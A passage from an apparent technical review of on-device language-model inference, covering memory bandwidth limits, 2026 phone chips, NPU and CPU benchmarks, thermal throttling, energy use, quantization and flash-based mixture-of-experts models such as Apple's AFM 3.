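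TOPS are even less reliable for comparing companies. The figure is a theoretical peak, calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the clock speed, and each seller chooses its own number format. TechInsights lists the 3 nm Dimensity 9500 at 100 TOPS, well above the estimate of 70 for Apple's 2 nm chip, but the difference gives very little indication of which chip runs a model faster. Triggs (2026), in *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead*, similarly argues that Apple's claim of twice the computing power need not mean twice the performance and does not show how the chip compares with its competitors.

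### Why a smaller transistor does not bring faster memory

Memory bandwidth is the number of data lines between the processor and the DRAM multiplied by the speed of each line. Apple's Pro phones kept 64 lines from 2020 to 2025, so all of their bandwidth growth came from faster lines. The speed of each line rose from about 4.3 to 9.6 gigabits per second as memory makers introduced faster generations of DRAM.

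Shrinking transistors does little to make adding lines easier. Each line needs a metal contact on the chip, a wire in the package that holds the chip and a matching contact on the memory. These parts are much larger than transistors and do not shrink with them. The circuits that send signals off the chip shrink slowly because they are partly analogue. More lines also cost more and take up more room.

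Apple seems to have added lines in 2026. The leak that MacRumors described listed 96 lines instead of 64, and Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine* notes that this exactly matches the 50% increase in bandwidth. Apple has not confirmed the number, but TechSpot reports that it called the connection the widest in any iPhone. The type of memory is less certain. The leak listed LPDDR5X, the same type as before, while Triggs cites reports of a newer, more expensive type.

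Apple also changed the package. Earlier iPhone chips had the DRAM stacked on top of the processor, but the A20 Pro has it alongside. The processor's heat no longer has to escape through the memory, and the processor can touch the phone's vapour chamber, a flat metal part that spreads heat. Apple says the phone can sustain up to 40% more performance than its predecessor. That figure doesn't isolate the contribution of 2 nm, because Apple changed the node, the processor design, the package and the cooling all at once.

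Using the extra bandwidth continuously would still be hard. Moving 115.2 GB per second at 3.7 to 7 picojoules per bit takes 3.4 to 6.5 watts, while a large phone can comfortably shed only a little over 4 watts. A vapour chamber can prevent hot spots, but all the heat has to leave through the same case.

### What the 2026 phone chips promise

Apple, MediaTek and Qualcomm all introduced 2 nm phone chips in September 2026. Apple's chip probably uses the basic N2 version and the other two N2P, according to Notebookcheck.

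The new node accounts for only part of the doubling of Apple's Neural Engine. Twice as many units at the same clock speed would take about 1.7 times the area on N2 and use 1.4 to 1.5 times the power. Yet the whole chip is almost exactly the same size as the A19 Pro, which Notebookcheck put at about 98.6 square millimetres. Apple must have given AI a larger share of the chip, made each unit simpler, or both.

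For someone using a language model, the extra bandwidth should matter more than the extra arithmetic speed. A phone with 40 TOPS and 76.8 GB per second of memory bandwidth, running an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, would need at least 0.4 seconds to read a 1,000-token email and about 11.2 seconds to write a 200-token summary. Doubling the arithmetic speed would save 0.2 seconds, while raising the bandwidth by half would save 3.7 seconds.

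The A20 Pro's Neural Engine also supports 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) for the first time. Triggs notes that Qualcomm and MediaTek already supported the format. FP8 saves bandwidth for a model that would otherwise use 16 bits. A model with 4-bit weights gains mainly in arithmetic, since its weights are already smaller than FP8.

MediaTek's main AI claim for the Dimensity 9600 Pro concerns only prefill, the stage when the model reads the prompt. The chip improves prompt processing by 51% over its predecessor, according to TechSpot's *MediaTek goes all-in on flagships with its first 2nm smartphone chip* (2026). On the OnePlus 15 that Cai and colleagues tested, reading 51% faster would cut about a quarter of a second from the 12.5 seconds needed for the same email and summary. Long prompts would benefit more. Reading a 20,000-token document on that phone would take about 9.5 seconds instead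 of 14, and an AI agent that reads many screens in succession would save time on each one.

Qualcomm similarly promises up to 50% faster prefill for 4-bit models on its sixth-generation Snapdragon 8 Elite, but it describes decode only as "faster" and gives no figure. Android Authority warns against reading the 50% as a direct increase in overall speed. Qualcomm would presumably advertise a large improvement in decode speed, so the missing figure suggests a modest gain.

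Manufacturers do sometimes advertise output speed. In 2025, MediaTek claimed that the Dimensity 9500 doubled the output speed of a model with 3 billion parameters. The bandwidth limit makes such a gain hard to achieve with faster arithmetic alone. The new chip may use fewer bits per weight or better speculative decoding, or the old one may have fallen well short of the speed its memory allowed. MediaTek also advertised support for models with about 1.58 bits per weight, so a change in model format could explain some of the gain. Output speed is therefore a poor way to compare two chips unless both run the same model at the same precision.

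### Running 30 billion parameters on a phone

Qualcomm and MediaTek both say that their new chips can run models with 30 billion parameters. *MediaTek unveils first 2nm chip to run 30 billion AI models* (Chen, 2026) reports MediaTek's claim. At 4 bits per weight, the weights of such a model take up about 16 GB, which is more than all the DRAM in a 12 GB phone.

Qualcomm expects this to work because the model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, and the phone moves experts between flash storage and DRAM as needed. The claim does not extend to dense models. A dense model of the same size would have to read all 16 GB for every token, so at 76.8 GB per second it could generate fewer than five tokens per second, even on a phone with enough memory to hold it.

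Such phones are possible. Qualcomm's previous chip already supported up to 24 GB of DRAM, according to Jon Peddie Research, and a phone with that much could keep the whole model in memory. But phones that use the chip may have less.

On a 12 GB phone, the speed of a mixture-of-experts model depends on how often the experts it needs for the next token are already in DRAM. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 1 GB of expert weights per token at 4 bits. The fastest phone storage reads roughly 4 GB per second, a small fraction of the speed of DRAM. If half of the required experts are missing from DRAM, the phone has to read 0.5 GB from flash for each token and can generate at most about 8 tokens per second. If only a tenth are missing, the limit rises to about 40. Predicting accurately which experts the model will need can therefore improve speed more than a new process node.

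Reading a prompt is harder, because different tokens use different experts and a long prompt will use nearly all of them. With half of the experts in flash, the phone would spend about two seconds fetching almost 8 GB before it could begin to answer. A 51% faster prefill saves only a quarter of a second on a short email.

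## What measurements on real devices show

Chip makers' advertised figures and the speed limits calculated from memory bandwidth both assume a cool phone, efficient software and no other apps competing for memory. In 2026 several research groups measured phones in less ideal conditions and found that heat and software often changed the results more than a newer chip did.

### How close a phone gets to its limit

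Cai and colleagues measured memory bandwidth and writing speed on the Xiaomi 15, a high-end phone from 2024, so their data can be used to check the calculation. Qwen2.5-7B has about 4.1 GB of weights at 4 bits. If the phone's memory delivered 76.8 GB per second, the usual theoretical bandwidth of LPDDR5X, it could write at most 19 tokens per second. The fastest software on its CPU wrote 13.2 tokens per second, about 30% less.

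Most of the shortfall comes from the memory. The CPU and GPU each read large blocks of data at only 57 to 60 GB per second. That lowers the limit to 14 or 15 tokens per second, and the CPU reached at least 90% of that limit. For a model of this size, the simple formula works well with measured bandwidth instead of rated bandwidth.

The estimate is less accurate for small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 0.8 GB of weights, so the same phone could in theory generate at least 70 tokens per second, but it generated 54. The likely reason is the fixed work per token that Lee and colleagues found on a gaming graphics card.

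Researchers disagree about how fast a model needs to be. Ehsani and colleagues ran eight models on the CPU of a Galaxy S25 Ultra and judged that only those with up to about 3 billion parameters were fast enough for conversation. The models with 8 and 9 billion parameters took well over ten seconds to process a prompt of about 100 tokens and generate up to 100 more. But a user can start reading before the answer is complete. Zou and colleagues cite an average reading speed of 4.8 tokens per second, and the Xiaomi 15 ran a 7-billion-parameter model well above that speed. Total time matters more for an AI agent, which must finish generating a command before it can act on it.

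### Slowing down in the heat

Most speed tests keep the phone cool. Cai's group started each test with the battery below 28°C, and Ehsani's group let the phone rest for 200 seconds between runs. Their results are a fair guide to how fast a phone answers a single short question, but they overstate its speed in longer use.

In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Pranay Tummalapalli and colleagues tested longer use directly by running Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4 bits on each device. They gave it the same 258-token prompt, a request for a long essay on consciousness, 20 times with one-second breaks.

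At its fastest, an iPhone 16 Pro wrote 40.5 tokens per second and finished that essay in 20 seconds. It averaged 25 tokens per second from the third run to the sixteenth, 38% below its peak, and 23.7 in the last four runs, 41.5% below. The paper gives conflicting figures for how much of this loss came within the first three runs, roughly 40% in one place and 27% in another. By either figure, the phone had slowed after less than a minute of writing.

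A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed down less. It peaked at 12.2 tokens per second and averaged 10.4 from the eighth run onwards, a drop of 15%. Its lowest speed was 22% below the peak. In earlier attempts, the phone had overheated and cut its graphics processor to the slowest setting, so the researchers kept the screen off and had the phone process the prompt in small pieces. The result therefore doesn't show that the Galaxy has better cooling.

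The two phones ran different software, so the iPhone's higher speed does not show that its chip is better, either. The Galaxy ran MLC-LLM, which was slow. Cai and colleagues tested the Xiaomi 14, which has the same Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip as the Galaxy. It generated 16.8 tokens per second with MLC-LLM and 45.7 with Alibaba's MNN software running on the CPU. The Galaxy also took 91 seconds to process the prompt, which the Xiaomi would have processed in about two seconds with the same software.

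A laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 graphics chip held a steady 132 tokens per second in the same test, but it drew 34 watts and used 12% of its battery on 20 essays.

A phone can generate more text before it gets uncomfortably hot if it generates the text more slowly. Zou and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-1.5B continuously on a phone whose back was already at 37°C. At the default clock speeds, the phone reached the 42°C comfort limit after 40 seconds and 690 tokens. At the most energy-efficient settings that still gave an acceptable speed, it took 165 seconds to reach the limit and generated 1,784 tokens. This lowered the speed from about 17 tokens per second to 11, which is still faster than most people read.

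### NPUs for reading, CPUs for writing

Cai and colleagues ran five models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on four Android phones. They compared five frameworks (the programs that load and run a model) on every processor each one supported. Prompts and answers were 256 tokens long. The table shows their main results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the OnePlus 15, with energy in millijoules (mJ).

| Processor and framework | Reading (tokens per second) | Writing (tokens per second) | Energy per token read | Energy per token written |
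|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, llama.cpp | 300 | 55.7 | 15 mJ | 97 mJ |
| GPU, llama.cpp | 755 | 50.3 | 11 mJ | 140 mJ |
| NPU, GENIE | 1,464 | 23.0 | 5.6 mJ | 320 mJ |
| NPU, MNN | 701 | 10.3 | 8.1 mJ | 250 mJ |
| NPU, MLLM | 967 | 34.3 | 4.1 mJ | 87 mJ |
| NPU, llama.cpp | 115 | 33.3 | 76 mJ | 160 mJ |

With GENIE, Qualcomm's own framework, the NPU processed the prompt almost five times as fast as the CPU and used about a third of the energy. But the CPU generated the answer more than twice as fast as the NPU, also using about a third of the energy. At these speeds, processing a 1,000-token email and generating a 200-token summary would take 9.4 seconds on the NPU alone and 6.9 seconds on the CPU alone. Using the NPU for the email and the CPU for the summary would take 4.3 seconds, plus the time needed to transfer the intermediate results. Most frameworks cannot yet do this because they use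 one processor for both phases.

The NPU's reading speed varied more than tenfold depending on the framework. An NPU has one unit for multiplying matrices and a weaker one for simpler operations on lists of numbers. In tests by Cai's group, the matrix unit did 24 times as much arithmetic per second as the weaker one. GENIE used the matrix unit, but llama.cpp, a popular open-source framework, used only the weaker one in the version they tested. MNN was slower than GENIE because it left part of each layer to the CPU, so the two processors had to keep exchanging data.

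Writing is slow on the NPU partly because its ordinary route to DRAM carries only 39.7 GB per second, about a third less than the CPU gets. Writing one token also takes about 533 operations, and many of them require a 20 to 30 microsecond exchange with the CPU before the NPU does 1 to 3 microseconds of useful work. If every operation needed one, these exchanges would add 11 to 16 milliseconds per token. NPU software also usually prepares for a fixed maximum length of text, such as 4,096 tokens, and does some of the work for that length even when the conversation is short. This lowered the writing speed by 20 to 24%.

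Better software can avoid some of these problems. The NPU has a second, faster route to memory that copies data in bulk into the NPU's own small memory store at up to 74 GB per second, but programmers have to schedule the copies themselves. With Qwen2.5-7B on the Xiaomi 15, GENIE generated 13.6 tokens per second on the NPU, slightly more than any framework did on the CPU. The ordinary route would have allowed fewer than 10, so GENIE was almost certainly using the faster one.

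That result came with a loss of quality, because GENIE also stored the model's intermediate results as 16-bit whole numbers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 13.6 on the CPU to 16.3. MLLM, which used the same format, was the only NPU framework in the table that used less energy than the CPU to write a token, but its perplexity was 27% higher. llama.cpp's NPU version failed altogether with two models, with a perplexity above 1,000, which a test of speed alone would have missed. Cai's group traced the failure to a bug that made it read the wrong part of memory.

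### A study with nearly the opposite result

Li, Qi and Chen (2026) found in *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* that the CPU was better at reading and the NPU slightly better at writing. They used llama.cpp to run four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 phone, and moved a growing share of each model's layers from the CPU to the NPU.

During reading, the main matrix multiplications took 1.27 to 1.62 times as long on the NPU as on the CPU. During writing, the NPU did them at least 1.5 times as fast, but the whole model ran only 5 to 20% faster. Requesting and completing a small operation took 8 to 22 times as long as the calculation itself. The NPU version of llama.cpp also had no code for one part of the model, so that part ran on the CPU.

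The disagreement about reading comes mostly from the software. In the table above, llama.cpp also reads more slowly on the NPU than on the CPU, while GENIE reads much faster. Li and colleagues' result therefore applies to llama.cpp at that stage of its development, not to NPUs in general.

The disagreement about writing speed is harder to explain. On a phone with the same chip, Cai's group ran Llama 3.2 3B with llama.cpp and measured 17.1 tokens per second on the CPU and only 3.9 on the NPU. Li's group found the NPU 14% faster than the CPU with the same model. The two groups used different versions of llama.cpp and different CPU settings. The CPU settings might matter a great deal, because Cai's group found that NPU speed drops sharply if the software starts more CPU threads (parallel streams of work) than there are available cores.

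Li and colleagues also found that running all of Llama 3.2 3B on the NPU drained the battery faster than running it on the CPU, by 22% with a prompt of about 320 tokens, 32% with 640 and 51% with 1,280. The gap grew because the phone spent more of its time reading longer prompts, and the version of llama.cpp they tested used the NPU badly during reading. These results are a good reason not to use that version on an NPU for long prompts. They are weak evidence about GENIE, which used less energy than the CPU to read prompts in Cai's tests.

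### Energy use

Cai and colleagues measured about 0.4 joules per written token for Qwen2.5-7B on the OnePlus 15, using the best software for either the CPU or the NPU. This is well above the 0.25 joules assumed in the battery calculation, even though it covers only the phone's chip. At 0.4 joules per token, a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens would use about 15% of a small phone's battery instead of 9%.

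Better settings can recover part of this. While the NPU works, the CPU repeatedly checks whether the NPU has finished. More frequent checks cut the energy per token by 31 to 38%, because the NPU spent less time switched on but idle. Changing how long the NPU waits before it goes to sleep saved 45 to 51%. Cai's group estimate that these two changes and a slower CPU would together save 53% and slow text generation by about 14%. They calculated this from the measured energy per token and the number of tokens in three sets of test questions. Even if GENIE's 320 millijoules per token in the table fell by that much, the NPU would still use more energy than the CPU does at its default settings. Lower clock speeds can save energy on the CPU too. With another small model, they roughly halved the CPU's energy use and made it about 13% slower.

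Zou and colleagues built EnerInfer, software that chooses clock speeds for the NPU and the memory. The best speeds differ from model to model, so they trained a program to predict them using measurements of 300 artificial models. With a minimum of 10 tokens per second, EnerInfer increased the number of tokens generated per joule by 50 to 65% on a high-end phone and 26% on a mid-range one, counting only the energy used by the NPU and the memory. In realistic tasks, such as polishing a text, the whole device used only 4 to 11% less energy, because the screen and other parts also draw power and the model was generating text for only about half of the time.

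Zou's group also compared a phone that polished a text itself with one that sent the text to a server. They report that local inference "consumes more than 138% of the power required by cloud offloading". Read literally, this means the phone drew about 38% more power when it did the work itself. The figure is the phone's average power and excludes what the server and the network used, so it is relevant to battery life but can't show which method uses less energy overall.

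### Stuttering apps

Zou's group also ran a model alongside nine everyday apps, including a browser and a video player. The apps slowed the model by at most 11%, which the researchers called negligible. They did not report how the model affected the apps.

Xin and colleagues found extra stuttering that varied widely between apps. The chat app Discord stuttered almost 18 times as often as normal. In standard speed tests, the OnePlus 13's CPU and GPU lost 37 to 50% of their performance, which put it on a level with phones two or three years older.

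When the researchers looked for the cause, they found that the CPU spent 3.8 times as long waiting for memory. The CPU and GPU were no busier than before, and the phone was not slowing itself down because of heat. On the phone's Snapdragon chip, the NPU's requests for data have the same top priority as the display's, and the operating system cannot limit them. The public source code for phones with MediaTek and Samsung chips suggests that those phones have similar problems.

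Pausing the model between tokens would be too slow to help. A screen that refreshes 120 times a second allows 8.3 milliseconds for each frame, and the most memory-intensive part of drawing a frame lasts only about 2 milliseconds. Once the NPU starts a piece of an 8-billion-parameter model, it cannot stop until it finishes that piece, which takes 5 to 8 milliseconds.

Xin's group solved this with speculative decoding. Their software, Sereno, splits the draft model into pieces that each take less than a millisecond and times every piece. If a piece takes longer than usual, another app is probably using the memory, so Sereno skips the rest of the draft and starts checking the guesses it has. This loses only a few guesses, which Sereno replaces with likely continuations from phrases it has already seen. Checking more tokens at once needs less bandwidth, and Sereno can also pause for a millisecond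 or two between pieces of the main model.

Across 30 apps, including five games, Sereno reduced stuttering by 58.5% on average compared with ordinary NPU software. About 6.2% of frames still stuttered, against 4.9% with no model running. The model also generated text 26% faster because of speculative decoding. Giving way to other apps reduced that speed. In social media apps, Sereno generated 16 tokens per second, about a fifth fewer than the 19.8 generated with ordinary speculative decoding, but the share of stuttering frames fell from 15.4% to 8.1%.

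Sereno needs 0.86 GB of extra memory, almost all of it for the draft model. That is easy to spare on the 24 GB phones in the study but not on an 8 GB phone. Reading a 512-token prompt also took 2.1 seconds instead of 1. In games on an older phone, Sereno removed only 30% of the stutters, versus 52% on the newer one, because the older chip was often slow to draw frames even when memory was free.

### Measured speeds and chip makers' claims

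The Hailo-10H, an NPU for small computers, shows how poorly TOPS predict writing speed. Its maker, Hailo, rates it at 40 TOPS. *LLM Inference at the Edge* attached it to a Raspberry Pi 5 and measured 6.9 tokens per second with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a speed that takes about 0.05% of the advertised arithmetic. Hailo's own figure for this model is 6.82 tokens per second, so at least in this case the maker's figure for writing speed was reliable.

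Phone NPUs may also fall short of their ratings in pure arithmetic. *LLM Inference at the Edge* lists the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3's NPU at 45 TOPS, but Cai and colleagues measured only about 16 TOPS with 8-bit numbers on that chip's successor. Part of the difference could come from the number format used for the rating, which a buyer can't easily check.

The four phones in Cai's study also show how much a new chip helps. Reading speed for Qwen2.5-1.5B with GENIE was 20% higher on one phone with the 2025 chip, and 33% higher on the other, than on the Xiaomi 15. Writing speed on the CPU with llama.cpp barely changed, at 53.9 tokens per second on the Xiaomi 15 and 55.7 and 51.6 on the two newer phones. This matches the arithmetic for a chip whose computing power grew more than its memory bandwidth. The previous chip generation seems to have increased writing speed more, but the size of the gain depends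 on the software. From the Xiaomi 14 to the Xiaomi 15, CPU writing speed rose by 56% with llama.cpp but only 8% with MNN.

Two phones with the same chip can differ in speed more than two generations of chips do. The OnePlus 15 and the Xiaomi 17 both have Qualcomm's 2025 chip and 16 GB of memory, but when running Qwen2.5-7B with GENIE, the OnePlus processed prompts at 1,411 tokens per second and the Xiaomi at 859. A cheaper phone may not be much slower than an expensive one. The mid-range phone that Zou and colleagues tested generated text only 12 to 16% more slowly than their high-end one, with models small enough to fit on both.

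All of these phones are older than the 2 nm chips of September 2026, so the results can't be used to check Apple's, Qualcomm's and MediaTek's claims about those chips. The studies also cover few devices. Li's group and Ehsani's group each used one phone, and *LLM Inference at the Edge* tested one unit of each device with one model and one prompt. Most of the phones were expensive Android models with Qualcomm chips. The only iPhone ran its model on the GPU, so the test did not measure the performance of Apple's Neural Engine.

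A fair test of the new chips would use the same model, number format and software version on the old and new phones. Switching software from MNN to GENIE on the OnePlus 15 more than doubled the NPU's reading speed, a bigger gain than the roughly 50% that MediaTek and Qualcomm promise from their new chips.

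## What developers report about fitting models into small memory

Better software helps a phone use its memory well, but it doesn't make the model smaller. To run a more capable model on the same phone, developers have to redesign the model. Their reports are better evidence of how these designs work than of how well they perform, because developers choose which results to publish.

### Training with 2-bit weights

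In a technical report, Apple (2025) describes the 3-billion-parameter model behind that year's Apple Intelligence features. The model has 2-bit weights, whereas many models that people run on phones have 4-bit weights. At 2 bits, the weights take up about 0.75 GB, compared with 1.5 GB at 4 bits and 6 GB at 16.

Two bits allow only four values per weight. If a developer trains a model normally and rounds the weights afterwards, the rounding errors are large and training can't compensate for them. Apple instead includes the rounding in training, a method called quantization-aware training.

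The training computer keeps a precise copy of every weight. At each step it rounds the copies to the four permitted levels, runs the model with the rounded weights, measures the model's errors in predicting the text and adjusts the precise copies. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the normal calculation would produce no adjustment. The computer therefore calculates the adjustment as if it had not rounded the weights, a shortcut known as the straight-through estimator.

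Suppose the four levels are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. A weight of 0.08 rounds to 0.05. If training gradually increases the weight, the model still uses 0.05 until the weight passes 0.10 and starts rounding to 0.15. Meanwhile, the other weights adapt to the rounded value that the phone will use.

The spacing of the levels matters because, if the largest weight in a group sets the range, one unusually large weight pushes the levels too far apart for the rest. Apple made the spacing trainable too, and chose a starting value that reduces the influence of such outliers. It also found that training was smoother with four levels placed symmetrically around zero than with a lopsided set that included zero.

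Some parts of the model keep more precision, including the table that turns tokens into numbers, at 4 bits per weight, and the KV cache, at 8 bits per value. Apple then trains adapters, small sets of extra weights, to recover some of the quality lost in compression. Patel and Singh say that Apple uses a different low-bit method and that reports of uniform 2-bit weights are mistaken. Apple's report describes 2-bit weights with four evenly spaced levels, so Patel and Singh's remark probably applies to an earlier model.

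Apple also improved the small model by using a larger one that never has to run on a phone. It made the larger model by expanding a trained copy of the small model into a mixture of experts, with 64 experts per expert layer, and training it further. The small model then learned from the larger model's predictions for the last 10% of training.

### Sharing the KV cache between layers

Apple split its model into two blocks. The first 62.5% of the layers store their own keys and values as usual. The remaining 37.5% reuse those from the first block instead of producing their own, so the cache is 37.5% smaller.

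Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 halves its remaining size. Together, the two changes reduce the cache to about 31% of its original size. If Llama 3 8B had the same design, its cache for 8,192 tokens would shrink from 1.07 GB to about 0.34 GB.

Sharing also speeds up prompt processing. The phone processes most prompt tokens only to obtain their keys and values, and the second block doesn't produce any, so those tokens can skip it. Apple says this cuts the wait for the first token by about 37.5%. Generating the response speeds up much less, because every new token still has to pass through all the layers.

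Images can also fill a cache quickly, so the model can process them at three levels of detail. Its fastest mode turns a picture into 9 tokens, and its normal mode turns it into 144. The most detailed mode uses 720 tokens to process an overview and four enlarged quarters.

### Earlier work on running models from flash

All of these methods still require the whole model to fit into DRAM. In *LLM in a flash*, Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2023) ran models about twice as large as the available DRAM on laptops and desktop computers.

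The main test model, OPT 6.7B, was unusual in that about 97% of the values inside its feed-forward layers (the part of each layer that holds most of the weights) were exactly zero for any given token. The weights attached to those zeros made no difference, so a small predictor estimated which values would be nonzero, and the computer fetched only the weights for those.

The table shows how long an M1 Max laptop spent moving weights for each token when half of the model fitted into DRAM.

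| Method | Read from flash per token | Read speed | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep half the model in DRAM and read the rest | 6.7 GB | 6.1 GB/s | 1,090 ms |
| Also predict which weights matter | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 738 ms |
| Also keep the weights used for recent tokens | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 164 ms |
| Also store weights that are used together side by side | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 87 ms |

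Prediction cut the amount of data read by 87% but the reading time by only a third, because flash is much slower at many small reads than at one large one. The last step helped by doubling the size of each read. Alizadeh and colleagues concluded that each read should be at least 32 KiB (about 33,000 bytes), with several running at once.

The method does not transfer well to newer models, most of which use a different mathematical function that rarely produces exact zeros. *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to leave weights out. A separate model with 302 million parameters reads the user's prompt and scores every row and column of the feed-forward layers. The main model keeps the highest-scoring ones, for a total of 3 billion parameters, and uses them for the entire answer.

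The two models learn together. In the first stage of training, the selector reads one passage of ordinary text and picks the weights that the main model uses to predict the next passage. In the second stage, it reads a user's request and picks the weights for predicting the answer.

With 3 billion parameters selected from 9 billion, the model performed nearly as well as the full model. It beat an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model by 8 percentage points on coding and 5 on mathematics, even though the ordinary model had trained on nearly twice as much text. Hou and colleagues also found that similar requests led to similar selections, so one selection can be used for a category of tasks.

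The developers report that choosing and loading the weights added less than 0.1 seconds per request. That is too optimistic for a phone that has to read the weights from flash. Even at 2 bits per parameter, 3 billion parameters take up 0.75 GB, and reading that much in 0.1 seconds would require 7.5 GB per second, nearly twice the speed of the fastest phone storage.

### Apple's 20-billion-parameter model

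In June 2026 Apple announced its third generation of models, AFM 3 (Apple Foundation Models), which it developed with Google. Two of the five models run on the user's device. AFM 3 Core is a new version of the 3-billion-parameter model. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. It builds on the method from Hou's group.

The full model stays in flash. When a request arrives, a small block of the network that is always loaded processes it and selects a set of experts. The phone copies those into DRAM and combines them with shared experts that every request uses. The result works like an ordinary small model. Unlike Hou's version, it periodically selects experts again while generating the answer, so they can change if the topic does.

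The number of active parameters depends on the feature. Speech uses 1 billion, for example. If the next request needs a larger version of the model, the phone can load just the missing weights.

Apple says it chooses experts once per prompt because the connection between flash and DRAM is too slow to swap weights for every token. A rough calculation supports this. At 2 bits per weight, as in the 2025 model, 20 billion parameters take up 5 GB and 4 billion take up 1 GB. If half of the active weights are shared and stay in DRAM, each new selection replaces at most 0.5 GB. The table gives the time spent reading experts from flash during a 200-token answer, at 4 GB per second for fast phone storage and at 1 GB per second for storage slowed by many small reads.

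| When the phone replaces the experts | Total read from flash | Time at 4 GB/s | Time at 1 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before the answer | 0.5 GB | 0.13 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Every 32 tokens | 3.5 GB | 0.9 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Every token | 100 GB | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |

For comparison, reading the active weights from DRAM 200 times takes about 2.6 seconds at 76.8 GB per second. With fast storage, replacing experts every 32 tokens would therefore add about a third to the time needed to generate the answer, while replacing them for every token would make the answer take about ten times as long. These are worst cases, because successive selections usually share some experts.

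An outsider's measurements fit these assumptions fairly well. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) watched Core Advanced run on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip, using the operating system's built-in file, memory and power monitors. The expert file was 4.95 GB, or almost exactly 2 bits per weight for 20 billion parameters. The model selected new experts about every 32 tokens and read them in blocks of 294,912 bytes, nine times the minimum Alizadeh's group recommended.

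Core Advanced and the separate models that screen requests for safety used 2.0 GiB of memory two seconds after a long request. An open model of similar size, loaded in the usual way, used about 15 GiB. About 636 MiB of Core Advanced stayed loaded all the time. If that is all 2-bit weights, it is about 2.7 billion parameters, so the share the computer has to swap may be smaller than the half assumed in the table.

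The Mac drew about 4 watts while running the model, which is roughly as much heat as a large phone can give off without becoming uncomfortable to hold. On 20 mathematics problems, Core Advanced used about a third as much energy as the most efficient open model that Simon tried, but it came last of the four models in the test. In its developer guide, Apple advises against using the on-device model for basic mathematics, code or logical reasoning. A test on one Mac doesn't show how fast the model runs on an iPhone, which has different storage and cooling.

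### What Apple tested

Apple's own graders compared answers from AFM 3 Core and its 2025 predecessor. They preferred the new model on 45.6% of text prompts and the old one on 23.3%, which presumably leaves about 31% with no preference. On questions about images, they chose the new model more than 61% of the time when they had a preference.

Those results are for the 3-billion-parameter model, which doesn't keep its experts in flash. For Core Advanced, Apple published only speech results. Listeners rated its voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the existing system. For conversational text, the ratings were 4.24 and 3.82. In dictation, graders preferred Core Advanced 44.7% of the time and the old system 17.6%. All the speech tests used the version with 1 billion active parameters.

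The results are good evidence that Apple's speech features improved. They don't show how much the other 19 billion parameters contributed, because Apple did not compare Core Advanced with an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model trained the same way. They also don't show how well Core Advanced writes or summarises with 3 or 4 billion active parameters, the sizes closest to those Hou's group tested.

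Apple's announcement gives no figures for speed, energy use, memory use or the time spent loading experts. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Apple had published no benchmark results. Apple promised to publish a technical report with further evaluations later in the summer. In late October, Simon wrote that Apple had still not published a model card, the usual summary of a model's design and limits. Simon assembled one from outside measurements.

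### Swapping experts for every token

Two developers have tried on iPhones what Apple considered too slow, with very different results.

Shams (2026), in *Paging the Experts*, ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. Each token uses 8 experts in each of 40 layers, for a total of 320 experts, or 540 MiB of weights. The phone generated only about 2 to 3 tokens per second.

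The rule for discarding experts affected how often the phone found the ones it needed already in memory. With 512 MiB set aside, it had room for 303 experts, slightly fewer than one token needs. When that space was full, the phone discarded the least recently used expert. Because the layers always run in the same order, each expert was discarded just before the next token could use it again. When Shams replayed five recorded requests under this rule, the phone never found an expert it needed already in memory. With 576 MiB, enough for 341 experts, it found 39% of them. When it discarded experts at random, it found 19% with only 512 MiB.

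*Millie 2* (Krause, 2026) reports a much faster system with a much larger model. The system runs a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 177 billion parameters, on an iPhone 18 Pro with 12 GB of DRAM. The compressed model takes up 56.3 GB of flash. In a short test, it wrote 14.1 tokens per second.

Krause got this speed by changing how the model picks experts. While one layer is calculating, the software predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts reading them from flash. It also gives a bonus to experts already in memory, so a slightly less suitable expert can be chosen if using it avoids a read. The software then makes the final choice for the next layer from the experts in memory. Krause trained the compressed model under these restrictions so it could adapt to them.

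In a simulation on server chips, the bonus reduced the typical number of experts read from flash from five per layer to one. The model has 48 layers, and each expert takes up about 1.9 MB at 3 bits per weight, based on the model's published dimensions. Reading five experts per layer would therefore require about 450 MB per token, which would limit even fast storage to about 9 tokens per second. With one expert per layer, the total falls to about 90 MB per token, or 1.3 GB per second at the measured generation speed, which a phone can handle.

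The compressed model lost little quality on most tests. It resolved 78.4% of the software problems in a standard benchmark while swapping experts this way, compared with 80.6% for the original. A smaller version, with most weights limited to three values, lost more, completing 53.9% of the tasks in a command-line benchmark, compared with 73.0% for the original.

Generation slowed during long use. The main version averaged 13.7 tokens per second over its first 512 tokens but 8.8 over 8,192. In an hour on battery power, without a fan, the smaller version generated 29,001 tokens at 8.1 per second, and the battery fell from 75% to 40%. At that rate, a reasoning model that generates 20,000 tokens would take about 41 minutes and use nearly a quarter of the battery.

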